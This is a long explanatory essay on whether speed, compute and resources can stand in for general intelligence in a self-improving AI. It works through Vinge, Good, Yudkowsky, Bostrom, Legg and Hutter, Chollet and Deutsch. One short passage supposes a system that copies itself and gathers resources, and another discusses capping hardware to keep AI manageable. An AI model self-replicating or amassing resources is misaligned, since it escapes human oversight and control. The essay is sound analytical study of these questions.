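# Whether speed or resources can replace general intelligence in a self-improving optimiser

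## What the question asks

A computer system that works on its own design can gain speed, acquire more hardware, data or money, or become able to solve problems it could not solve before. Since the 1960s, writers on artificial intelligence have argued about where repeated changes like these would lead. Much of the argument depends on how far speed and resources can replace the ability to solve new problems.

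Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, doubted that speed alone could replace general intelligence. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence that people had conflated. "Weak superhumanity" was his term for a mind like ours that runs faster. He thought even this would be formidable, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than his jailers would have years to devise advice for them that would also set him free. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speed, though he admitted that it was hard to say precisely what.

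At that same millionfold speed, the dog's thousand years would pass in under nine hours. Intuitively, this makes no difference if the dog's mind is otherwise unchanged. Speed affects how soon a mind reaches a thought, so if a dog would never learn algebra in a thousand ordinary years, running its mind faster won't help. Vinge added in brackets that a dog mind "cleverly rewired" and then run at high speed might give a different result (a slightly different text of the same year, *Technological Singularity*, lacks this remark). Rewiring is a change in ability, and something has to do the rewiring. If a fast process could rewire itself, speed would lead to greater ability after all.

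### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

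The argument depends on the word "better", but Good did not say better at what. Although he thought computers would probably pulse a million times faster than the brain, he expected that an ultraintelligent machine would also need to be "ultraparallel", doing a great many things at once. He credited machines with speed and accuracy in routine calculation, and people with imagination. So he did not think a fast clock was enough to make the first ultraintelligent machine. He declined to guess what principles the later machines, designed by other machines, would use. A machine might build a successor that is better in the ordinary sense of the word because it has the same thoughts sooner, runs on ten times as much hardware, or has thoughts its designer could not have had.

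The philosopher David Thorstad, who doubts that the explosion will happen, points out in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that any claim of this kind has to name the quantity that grows. He takes Good to mean general intelligence, the ability to reach goals across many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. Given Good's definition, that is probably what he meant, but it is less clear that his premises show general intelligence would grow. To show that, he would also need something like the philosopher David Chalmers's "proportionality thesis", on which an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If this were true of speed but not of intelligence, the machines would still go on designing better machines, but the later ones would think much the same thoughts, only much faster.

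### Optimisers and what they can gain

An optimiser is any process that pushes the world towards states that rank high on some goal or criterion, whether or not it thinks. This definition is more useful than picturing the improving system as a person, which causes some of the confusion. A chess program is an optimiser, and Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in a survey of the intelligence explosion, used chess programs to argue that a machine can reshape the world according to its preferences without being conscious. Natural selection is also an optimiser, with reproduction as its criterion. Vinge described it as a slow problem solver that uses the world as its own simulator, whereas people can run the "what ifs" in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster.

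Natural selection also complicates the dog example. No dog has ever rewired its own mind, but selection, which has no insight, produced human minds from animals no brighter than dogs. It took hundreds of millions of years and a planet full of animals.

Self-improvement is work a system does on itself or its successor that makes later improvement easier. It is recursive when it repeats. A chess program that learns to play better chess doesn't improve itself in this sense unless better chess helps with the next round of changes. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) restated Good's thesis as a question about returns on investment. A system uses its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, and the question is how much additional thinking these give it for the next round.

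Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated the possible answers with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi ran in Chicago in December 1942. The number to watch was *k*, the average number of new neutrons that result from the fissions one neutron causes. Below 1 a reaction dies away, and above 1 it feeds itself. Fermi's pile reached 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. Yudkowsky attached three scenarios to the number:

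- With *k* below 1 there is an "intelligence fizzle". Each further step in performance costs exponentially more computing power, so that millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann accomplish only logarithmically more than one.
- With *k* slightly above 1, machines add to economic growth of the sort the world already knows, though perhaps at a much higher rate.
- With *k* well above 1 there is an explosion. The argument for this one is that human ancestors gained a great deal in intelligence without exponentially more evolution at each stage, and that people have never been able to reinvest the gains in their own brains, as a machine could.

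He did not intend an argument by analogy, and he thought that nobody understood cognitive algorithms well enough to calculate the figure. Another difficulty matters more for speed and resources: a single *k* combines three kinds of investment whose returns may differ greatly. A system might get a large return from renting servers and almost none from rewriting its algorithms, and the total would not show which investment had produced the gain.

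This report therefore distinguishes four kinds of gain. Speed is how quickly a system completes a given piece of work. Compute is the amount of calculation it can perform, which depends on its hardware and how long that hardware runs. Resources are whatever it can use to pursue its goals, including compute, energy, matter, money, data and access to other systems. Ability means general intelligence. These categories can overlap. A faster chip increases both speed and compute, while a second chip increases compute but may not speed up a calculation in which each step depends on the one before.

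The categories blend easily in recent forecasts. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by Google DeepMind researchers, multiplies three yearly growth rates into one figure for "effective compute". Hardware per dollar improves about 1.5 times a year, spending on hardware grows about 2.5 times, and algorithms become about 3 times more efficient. The product is about 11, which the report rounds down to 10. The first two factors are resources. The third, algorithmic efficiency, measures how much less compute it takes to reach a fixed level of performance that systems have already achieved.

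The same researchers work out what that falling price would do by itself. If the compute cost of a fixed AI workload drops fourfold each year, a job that costs a billion dollars today will cost about a quarter of a million in six years and just under a thousand dollars in ten. They call the result "Cognitive Industrialization" and expect it to affect job markets, education and politics even if the best systems never become more capable. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether the falling price would also make those systems more capable. Progress would be slow if each equal step in capability took exponentially more effective compute, and exponential if capability grew in proportion to effective compute.

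### Bostrom's three forms

The usual vocabulary for this question comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Superintelligence is, roughly, an intellect that far exceeds human performance in virtually every domain that matters, and Bostrom distinguished three forms of it. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), a paper on limiting what AI systems can do, gives the definitions.

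A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". Bostrom's simplest example is a simulation of a whole human brain on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces the passage in which he says that such a simulation could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon at ten thousand times human speed, and do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day at a million times.

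A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing cognitive system across many very general domains. It does best at tasks that can be divided into parts, and adding members or organising them better improves its performance.

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter", much as people are smarter than other animals. It can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all.

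*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, compares the speed, collective and quality forms of superintelligence to three ways of becoming a better baker: baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. The guide also suggests that the collective form may be more a means to the other improvements than a separate kind of improvement, since a comparable fast mind could do anything a crowd can do at least as well, without having to divide the task or communicate between members. For example, someone who thinks and acts at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one.

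Readers of the guide disagreed about how well scientific progress scales with the number of scientists. One claimed that significant advances per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists rose by about as much, and blamed poor organisation. The count behind this claim is unpublished, so it is weak evidence. Another reader, who had worked on graphene, replied that the easy experiments had been done and that each new one was far more complicated than the last. The disagreement matters for machines because better organisation would solve the first reader's problem for a large collective, but would help much less if the research itself had become harder.

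Bostrom thought that each of the three forms of superintelligence has its own "direct reach", the tasks that suit it. He thought their "indirect reach" is the same, because each could in time build the others. For example, a brain simulation that did a millennium of work per day could spend some of that time on computer science and eventually design a mind better than its own.

This is compatible with Vinge's view, despite appearances, because a speed superintelligence by definition starts with everything a human intellect can do, including AI research. The fast dog does not, so it is not a speed superintelligence. Bostrom's claim is about what follows once a system has enough ability to work on minds. He doesn't specify how much ability is enough, how long "in time" is, or how much hardware the system would need. An early transhumanist *FAQ* that also used the dog example warned that the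 line between weak and strong superintelligence may not be clear-cut.

The distinction still matters in practice, because restricting a system's resources does not cap its ability if ability does not follow from resources. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* proposes to keep AI systems manageable by restricting memory, clock speed or electricity, but concedes that a machine held to human speed in this way could be qualitatively superintelligent.

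### Three questions in one

Whether speed or resources can replace intelligence turns out to be several questions, and an answer to one need not settle the rest.

In *Genius dogs*, a playful message to a mailing list, Bostrom (1997) considered whether speed and resources could replace general intelligence in principle. He began by observing that any ordinary person with enough scrap paper, time and patience can carry out the steps of any computation. If the workings of a genius's brain amount to a computation, as he assumed, then a fast enough person with the right instructions could reproduce them, and so could poodles. His recipe is to train twenty poodles to respond to coloured lights with a push of the paw, then copy their brains into a virtual world on a "Jupiter brain", a hypothetical computer the size of a planet. There the dogs run back and forth along a tape and carry out simple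 instructions. Because dogs become bored at different times, the majority vote counts as the output, and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. The instructions make up either a general algorithm for intelligence or a simulation of a human genius.

The kennel as a whole would do brilliant work, but no single poodle would have human insight, so Vinge's intuition about the single dog still holds. All the ability is in the program on the tape, which somebody had to find. The recipe does show that parts with little intelligence can together do brilliant work, given enough speed and the right program. Whether speed alone could also find the program is a question about search.

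The question is partly how much extra speed or resources it takes to match a given gain in ability. The amount may well differ from task to task, and replacing intelligence this way would be impractical if matching one genius took a planet-sized computer. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) objects to the idea that growing an intelligent algorithm is only a matter of adding enormous amounts of compute. The paper takes from Bostrom's book the relation that a system's intelligence grows in proportion to both the effort that goes into improving it and how readily it responds to that effort. More hardware can raise the effort, but if the response is close to zero, as it presumably is with a dog left to think faster, intelligence will barely grow.

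A related question is whether a system needs general intelligence to be catastrophically dangerous. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of Bostrom, argues that his case for an intelligence explosion requires superhuman performance only in the domains used to increase intelligence, and that the risks can be described in terms of well-understood narrow tasks. Even without an explosion, a system might be dangerous if it copies itself or gathers resources, which are useful for almost any goal, while understanding very little of the world it spreads through. This might be true even if resources could not replace intelligence, because doing enormous damage may not take much intelligence.

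## How intelligence is measured apart from speed and resources

Whether speed or resources can replace intelligence depends partly on whether the definition of intelligence takes into account what a system uses to succeed. On a results measure, a system is intelligent if it does well, whatever it uses. An efficiency measure compares its results with what went into them, such as time, calculation, data or knowledge that the designers built in. If a system needs a million times more hardware than a rival to do equally well, the two are equally intelligent on a results measure, but the rival is far more intelligent on an efficiency measure that counts hardware.

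### Scoring results alone

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a very general results measure. They boiled down some seventy existing definitions to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turned this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in light of everything that has happened so far.
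- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of what the agent observes next and how much reward it receives. Agent and environment take turns.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
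- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight. Each extra bit of description halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. The weights cannot all be equal, because there are infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data.

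Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low on this measure. It plays chess superbly, but chess is a single, fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program could score higher by keeping a table of which actions earned reward after which observations and usually repeating the best one. It would play terrible chess, but many environments contain some regularity that such a table can capture.

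Legg and Hutter deliberately left how an agent chooses its actions out of their formula. They considered definitions that mention limited resources, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil's, and called the addition "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits on computation are unavoidable, they already affect how well an agent does, so the definition need not mention them. If somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the machines built with it were intelligent. People also don't usually judge intelligence relative to the resources it uses. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

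Legg and Hutter did not care whether an agent was clever or absurdly wasteful inside, so long as it could solve a huge range of problems. They held to this even for a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an unfeasibly large table. Many people feel that such a machine would have no intelligence at all. Legg and Hutter considered efficiency important but separate from intelligence, and described getting the most intelligence per unit of computation as a key goal of AI research.

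An agent's score depends on how much experience it needs to learn, though not on how much it calculates. The value V adds up reward from the first move onwards, so an agent that learns from a few observations will collect more than one that needs thousands.

The weighting has attracted more criticism than the exclusion of speed and resources. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights are also somewhat arbitrary, since the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Legg and Hutter admitted that changing the language can change which of two agents scores higher. Nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, either. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*,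 described the measure as only asymptotically computable, which makes a practical test hard to build.

These difficulties matter for whether speed or resources can replace intelligence, because the choice of environments affects how far brute calculation can go. The rules of chess are short, but perfect play would take more computation than is feasible. Kolmogorov complexity depends on a program's length, not its running time, so an environment can count as simple even if predicting it takes an enormous amount of computation. For a practical test, Legg and Hutter suggested replacing it with a measure that includes the environment's running time, but this would still not limit how long the agent could calculate.

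### Counting bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposed a way to score a single outcome. It requires a way to count the possible outcomes and rank them by the optimiser's preferences. The number of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divided by the total number, gives the probability of doing that well by chance. Optimisation power is the number of times 1 must be halved to reach that probability. An outcome in the top quarter scores 2 bits, and one in the top thousandth scores about 10.

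This still measures results. The economist Robin Hanson could not yet see what distinguished it from wealth and power, which also help people achieve unlikely goals. Another reader thought wealth was just a way of outsourcing intelligence. Yudkowsky replied that his next post would deal with Hanson's objection. According to the summary in *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, he answered that getting from optimisation power to intelligence requires dividing by the resources used, or by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into building the system.

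A guessing game shows the effect of dividing optimisation power by the number of guesses or questions used. Suppose the goal is to name a number picked from 2^20, or 1,048,576, possibilities. Random guessing takes about a million guesses on average, or half that if the guesser never repeats a number. A player who asks yes-or-no questions that halve the remaining range each time needs twenty. Both players find the one correct number, so both score 20 bits of optimisation power. But the questioner gets one bit per question, while the guesser who repeats numbers gets about 0.00002 bits per guess, so the questioner is about 52,000 times as efficient.

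A guess is also a yes-or-no question ("is it 731,204?"), but a bad one, because the answer is almost always no, which rules out only one number. The questioner's advantage comes from knowing that the numbers are ordered and that "is it in the upper half?" splits them evenly. It also depends on someone being willing to answer that question. If the only possible replies were "right" and "wrong", the questioner would have to guess like everyone else and would lose the 52,000-fold advantage.

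So the number of bits reflects how rare a good outcome is, which may have little to do with how hard it is to find. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (Yudkowsky, 2008) compared two tasks. The first is to write ten million binary digits so that no two neighbours differ. Only two sequences qualify, all ones and all zeros, so success is worth 9,999,999 bits. The second is to write ten million binary digits that play as a pleasant song when read as an audio file. Far more sequences qualify, so success is worth fewer bits, but this task is much harder than the first, which a few lines of code can solve.

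Yudkowsky answered that the first task looks easy because people see the short program immediately, without noticing the work their minds did to find it. For someone who tried random sequences and learned only whether each one passed, the identical digits would be harder to find than the song. One reader objected that this changed the problem, and that the digits would still be much easier to find if the tester gave partial credit. They seem to have been talking about different things. Yudkowsky wanted a baseline independent of any search method, but a task's difficulty always depends on the searcher and on what it can learn during the search.

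### Buying skill with data or built-in knowledge

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that a high score on a known task reveals little about a machine's intelligence, because its developers can reach any level of skill by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. Someone who plays chess well is probably intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and the player must have used a general ability to learn it. The same inference fails for a chess program, because its skill may come entirely from its programmers' intelligence.

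Chollet used a lookup table to illustrate how a program can gain skill through data. The table stores situations with the right response to each, and the program handles a new situation by finding the most similar stored one and giving its response. With enough stored examples, it can master any task for which people can generate unlimited data, such as any video game. But its ability to handle situations unlike its examples depends only on the rule for judging similarity, which stays the same however many examples it stores. In 2019 Chollet thought the evidence suggested that deep-learning systems of the time were much like this table, although he allowed that later ones might generalise better.

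Intelligence, for Chollet, is how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks. Leaving aside an average over the different courses of training a system might receive, each task contributes

value of the task × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in the range. Skill here means a fixed standard on the task, or else the best the system can reach. The remaining terms rest on the same idea of the shortest program that Legg and Hutter used. Priors are the share of the shortest adequate solution that the untrained system already contains. Experience is the information it then receives about the solution, counting at each step only what is both relevant and new to it. Generalisation difficulty lies between 0 and 1. It is the share of the solution that somebody would still have to write if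 they had the untrained system and the simplest program that does perfectly in training.

If two systems reach the same skill on equally difficult tasks, the one that needs half as much prior knowledge and experience scores twice as high. A system that starts out with the answer scores zero, because it has no need to generalise. The same is largely true of the lookup table when its examples cover every situation it will meet. Chollet also built the ARC benchmark, a set of coloured-grid puzzles with only a few examples each, to test for this kind of intelligence.

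Chollet rejected the single absolute scale that Legg and Hutter wanted. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, any two optimisation methods do equally well when averaged evenly over every possible problem, so an ability can only be general relative to some range of tasks. He proposed using the tasks that matter to humans. Legg and Hutter had already answered an earlier objection based on the theorem by pointing out, correctly, that their own average does not weight all environments evenly. But that defence relies more heavily on their preference for simple environments, the part of their measure that critics like least.

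Chollet didn't claim that his definition was the only true one, and others have been cautious about it. One speaker in *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a paper written as a dialogue, doubts that the broad everyday notion of intelligence amounts to acquiring skills efficiently, but finds it hard to deny that doing so is one manifestation of intelligence.

Chollet's formula does not include computation, time or energy. He listed them as things that one might add for particular purposes, but he thought efficiency with information was the more useful guide for research at the time. Suppose two programs start with the same amount of knowledge and see the same three examples of a puzzle. One identifies the pattern, while the other tries a billion candidate programs until it finds one that fits the examples and also works on new cases. Both get the same score. So under Chollet's definition,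 extra computation can substitute for intelligence but extra data cannot.

### Two programs that differ only in speed

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) asked whether the faster of two programs is more intelligent if both give the same output for every input. He had just argued that faster hardware does not necessarily produce more intelligence, and he saw that the same could then be said of software that computes the same thing more efficiently.

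The two programs get the same score on universal intelligence, which measures only behaviour, because they behave identically. They also get the same score on Chollet's formula, provided they start with the same knowledge and learn from the same data. Dividing optimisation power by time gives the faster program a higher score, but dividing it by the number of steps gives both programs the same score if the extra speed comes from a faster processor.

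The two programs tie on universal intelligence because agent and environment take turns in the formula, so a program that spent a century on each move would score no lower. Most real environments keep changing while the agent thinks. The formula could represent this by having the slow program do nothing for many turns while it thinks, but then the two programs would no longer behave identically, and the faster one may well collect more reward.

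Whether a faster program scores higher on a results measure also depends on how it uses the time it saves. Hutter pointed out that many AI programs are "anytime" algorithms, which have an answer ready whenever they are stopped and a better one if they run for longer. A chess program that finishes in a tenth of the time can use the rest to look further ahead. It will then play different and probably better moves, and its score will rise. If it sits idle instead, its score won't change.

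More computation helps only if the algorithm uses it well. Given unlimited computation, some algorithms reach the best possible answer on simple, well-defined problems, but they tend to level off below the best on messier ones, which usually involve learning. According to Hutter, his theoretical agent AIXI, which no real computer could run, would make optimal decisions in any situation if it had infinite computation.

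Some tasks have a ceiling on intelligence, beyond which only speed and information can improve. Nobody can play noughts and crosses more intelligently than a player who never makes a mistake. Hutter still thought that intelligence in general is more than speed. He wrote that humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster, and dogs are more intelligent than worms, even if we can't pinpoint what makes the difference. He concluded that drawing a clear boundary between speed and intelligence is "non-trivial".

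Where one draws the line between intelligence and speed or resources can change how much progress AI appears to have made. Hutter suggested that human-level AI could still be a long way off if progress has come mainly from better hardware, speed is independent of intelligence, and human beings are truly intelligent, though he admitted that this was "a lot of ifs". A measure based on results would count all of the same progress as a gain in intelligence.

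### What to divide by

Yudkowsky wanted to take resources into account when measuring intelligence because natural selection would otherwise look as intelligent as human engineers. Selection has produced remarkable designs, but it had 3.85 billion years. He thought human engineers with that much time and 10^44 experiments would make products overwhelmingly better than anything in biology.

Hanson objected that simply dividing optimisation by the resources used makes little sense, and Yudkowsky largely conceded the point. In Yudkowsky's example, one mind achieves 40 bits of optimisation with a trillion calculations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. The ratio is the same, but the second mind is probably much better designed. Bits are logarithms, so a random guesser would need about a trillion times as many guesses to get from 40 bits to 80, while the second mind needed only twice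 as many calculations.

He fell back on a more modest comparison, in which one system is more intelligent than another if it does better with the same resources. This ranks systems without assigning them numbers, but it can't rank every pair. As a commenter noted, one mind might do better with few resources and another with many, and then it is unclear which is more intelligent.

It is also hard to decide what counts as the same resources. In the guessing game, a computer that makes one guess every microsecond finds the number in about a second, while a person who asks one good question a minute needs twenty minutes. The person is 52,000 times more efficient in the number of questions, but the computer is over a thousand times more efficient in time. It would be strange to call the computer more intelligent for that reason, but the phrase "resources used" allows it.

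Another commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* took this further, arguing that something is a resource only if it could serve several goals and using it for one makes it unavailable for the others. What counts as a resource then depends on what the agent ultimately wants. An agent whose only aim is to find the number gives up nothing by guessing all afternoon, because it has no other use for the time. The commenter concluded that it makes sense to ask how efficiently an agent uses its resources to pursue an intermediate goal, but not to pursue everything it wants, because then it has nothing else to save them for. If that is right, no single efficiency figure could apply to agents with very different goals, which is the sort of comparison Yudkowsky wanted to make.

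Dividing a person's results by her resources can understate her intelligence when she has more money than she needs. Suppose a woman can do a job with a thousand dollars, and then inherits a million. Her measured intelligence falls about a thousandfold, though the extra money has not made her less intelligent. The natural fix is to divide by what the job requires, which is still a thousand dollars. This works if one knows the requirement, but an outside observer sees only what she spends, and a rich person with no reason to economise may spend far more than she needs to.

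The earlier optimisation that went into building a system also complicates measurement. Yudkowsky observed that Deep Blue's programmers did their work once, while the machine has to search afresh in every game. Deep Blue looks extremely inefficient if all the programmers' effort is counted towards the first game, but that effort becomes almost negligible per game when spread over a million games. Chollet deals with part of this problem through his term for priors, which depends on how much of the solution the untrained system contains, not on how much work it took to put it there. He acknowledged that fully quantifying prior knowledge would generally be impractical, and recommended comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge.

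Hanson's alternative was to borrow the production function from economics, which gives a system's output on a task as a function of all its inputs and features. It can be used to work out how much the output changes when one input changes. Yudkowsky doubted that this was much less naive, since it only replaces the total output and the total resource with small changes in each. He added that economists rely on market prices to compare unlike things, whereas an intelligent system has to work out for itself what things are worth. Ideas also do not add up as tonnes of steel do, since two copies of the same file are worth about as much as one. These difficulties are serious for measuring intelligence in general, but less so for estimating how much more of one input would make up for having less of another on a given task.

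### Exchange rates

Under universal intelligence, or any other measure of results, speed and resources can replace better thinking by definition, because anything that improves an agent's results raises its score. Comparing systems only at equal resources, as Yudkowsky ended up doing, rules out this replacement by definition, because it removes any advantage in resources. Chollet's measure rules it out for data and built-in knowledge but not for computation. People who accept different definitions could agree about everything a machine will do and still disagree about whether its hardware had made it more intelligent.

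They can usefully disagree about the exchange rate, meaning how much extra speed or resources a system needs to match a given gain in ability. In the guessing game, the guesser needs about 52,000 guesses for each question the twenty-questions player asks. A guesser who works 52,000 times faster will finish at about the same time, and anyone who cares only about the result will not notice the difference.

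That rate holds only for a game of that size. With 2^10 numbers to choose from, the guesser needs to be about a hundred times faster, and with 2^40, about 27 billion times. A guesser with a millionfold advantage in speed would win easily at the first two sizes but be more than 27,000 times too slow at the third. The rate can also depend on how much of a resource a system already has. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* wondered whether a human mind with ten times the memory would work even slightly better, or would be overwhelmed.

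For some tasks, no amount of extra speed can make up for a lack of intelligence. If a situation is unlike anything stored in Chollet's lookup table, a faster processor will only produce the wrong answer sooner. More data might solve the problem, but only if somebody can collect the right examples in advance.

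## What a faster mind gains

How much a mind gains from thinking faster depends on whether its environment speeds up too. Hutter compared what happens when an agent, its environment or both run faster. The agent could be, for example, a scholar who receives one letter a day and spends the day working out her reply.

Suppose the scholar and the postal service both become a thousand times faster. She still gets one letter for each day she experiences, and she writes the same replies in the same order. Hutter imagined a whole virtual world sped up in this way. Its inhabitants would notice no change unless they could see outside, where everyone would seem to have slowed down. People outside would see a thousand days of correspondence in one day, which might be very useful to them, but the scholar would write nothing wiser than before.

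If only the post speeds up, a thousand letters arrive each day and the scholar has about 86 seconds for each. This has the same effect as slowing her down, but it need not make her stupider. Hutter compared it to having slow colleagues who suddenly start answering promptly. More information can improve each decision if the agent has enough compute to process it. He thought there should be some limit to how much information such an agent could use, or even search through.

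If only the scholar speeds up, she has a thousand days to think about each letter, and a correspondent living at ordinary speed will probably get a far more thoughtful reply the next day. But each letter contains no more news than before, and by her own calendar she now hears from the world about once every three years. If she has to make a decision on each of her own days, she will make nearly all of them without any new information. Hutter therefore concluded that a slower environment makes decisions more intelligent but less informed, per unit of the agent's own time. He also suspected that there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information, though he found this much less clear.

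A very fast machine in the ordinary world would be in the scholar's position, with plenty of time to think and not much news.

### Deutsch's threshold

More time to think helps only a mind that can eventually have the right thoughts. The physicist David Deutsch, who helped to found quantum computing, argued in a 2022 podcast interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *David Deutsch*, that any mind able to create explanations can in principle understand whatever can be understood. On his view, such minds would differ only in speed and memory.

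As hardware, a human brain can run any program that a computer can, given enough time and memory, and if some other being had more of either, people could use the same technology to catch up. Deutsch argued that even if love or mathematical insight needed a special piece of brain, an artificial device could do the same job by working out which signals to send, because any such piece affects the rest of the brain only through electrical and chemical signals.

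The astrophysicist Martin Rees has speculated that some aspects of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The forum thread *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* reproduces Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argued that if human brains are merely too slow or too small, computers can help, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If they lack something that no amount of speed or memory can supply, then part of the world is inexplicable, and Deutsch considered that view no better than believing in the supernatural.

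If Deutsch is right, speed and memory can make up for any difference in intelligence between minds that can explain things at all. Bostrom's quality superintelligence would just be a speed superintelligence with a good memory. In principle, a slow-motion recording could test this. Hutter imagined outsiders who record a very fast virtual society and play it back slowly. He thought they could follow what was happening if intelligence had an upper limit and humans were not too far below it, which he considered unlikely. On Deutsch's view, they could always follow it eventually, though they might have to study for a very long time first.

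Vinge thought that a superhuman mind could be more than a fast human one, so he would have to reject this. I think Deutsch's argument allows him to.

Rees's speculation requires only that humans cannot explain part of the world, not that it is inexplicable. Chimpanzees cannot understand quantum theory, but that does not make it supernatural. Deutsch can answer that chimpanzees are below the threshold and people are above it, but this assumes that there is only one threshold. In the book he "tentatively" assumed that the abilities that make someone a person all arrive in one jump. In the interview he agreed that no experiment could refute his belief that all interesting problems are soluble, and defended it by arguing that contrary claims are bad explanations.

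Contributors to the forum thread raised a more practical difficulty. One argued that a limit on memory in effect limits which concepts a person can entertain. Another replied that people can always make more memory. A third answered that the understanding may then belong to the person and the equipment together, and the person alone may still be baffled. He said he could have taught his kindergarten self to carry out every step of a piece of Boolean logic, but the child would not have known why he was doing it and could not have worked out the steps again if he forgot them.

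Someone else made the same point with the Ackermann function, a simple rule that produces extremely large numbers. With an endless notebook and endless time, he could compute one of its values by rote without understanding the result. A defender of Deutsch objected that Deutsch never equated computing with understanding. That seems correct, but it weakens Deutsch's case. Computer science shows that a universal computer can run any program, but if understanding takes more than running a program, this doesn't show that human understanding is universal too.

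Being able to run any program also does not mean knowing which one to write. A monkey with an infinitely fast computer might know that it wants bananas, but it would not know what program to write to get them. Bostrom's poodles could reproduce a genius only because somebody else had written their instructions.

### The dog and the Babylonian

Deutsch and Vinge agree that rewiring a dog's brain could give it abilities that speed alone would not. Deutsch told Patel that a dog stuck in a bush can only shake itself until it gets free, because it has no concept of making matters worse for a while in order to escape. Thinking faster would not give it that concept, but he said evolution could easily have done so if dogs had lived where this happened often. He also guessed that someone could program an ape with a full human intellect by making intricate changes to its neurons, although he thought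 it would be highly immoral. Vinge made much the same point in his remark about a "cleverly rewired" dog.

So we can't tell from the dog example whether a mind could exceed human intelligence in anything but speed. Patel's example of a cat might be more helpful. The cat climbs onto a counter and jumps on a door handle to open the door, though it has never seen another cat do this. Patel thought this looked like a theory followed by an experiment, and so like a limited form of creativity. Deutsch thought that a sophisticated inherited program could produce the same behaviour in a new setting, and that the next cat with that program would do the same. The disagreement matters because if creativity comes in degrees, humans may also have only a limited form of it, and some other mind could have more.

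The Babylonian mathematician is a better test of what speed does for a mind already above Deutsch's threshold. A sceptic of the intelligence explosion once asked, in effect, whether he would discover modern science if uploaded into a supercomputer. Suppose he runs a million times faster, never ages and has all the memory he wants. About 3,600 years separate the mathematicians of Old Babylonia from Bernhard Riemann, who described curved spaces in 1854. The upload would live through that many years in about 32 hours.

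An ancient scholar with a much faster mind would probably get a long way in mathematics, which needs little information from outside. Riemann worked out his geometry decades before Einstein used it. But the 3,600 years of actual history included many mathematicians, who argued with each other and had different teachers, problems and mistakes. One man might spend a million years elaborating the ideas he started with. He would have no outside prompt to notice that his number system was clumsy or that he should look for proofs, and thinking faster wouldn't help him find out if he never thought to ask.

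Deutsch's own remarks suggest that this danger is real. Patel pressed him on the 21 to 24 per cent of Americans whom a national literacy survey put at its lowest level, and who cannot find the expiry date on a driving licence. Deutsch insisted that nothing in their hardware prevents so many people from learning quantum computing. But he said that people who think in terms of pride, manliness and fear, as he supposed people did before the Enlightenment, would first have to learn much more than a new language. They could learn it from a civilisation that already has it, whereas the Babylonian has no such civilisation to learn from.

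Deutsch also blamed a stultified academic culture for the slowdown that Patel saw in recent research, and said that unlimited horizons do not guarantee progress. His claim is therefore compatible with nearly any outcome for the Babylonian, who could understand relativity if he came across it but might never come across it. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposes judging whether a machine is superintelligent by its ability to produce disruptive insights of this kind. Nobody has been able to test whether a million years of ordinary thought would produce them.

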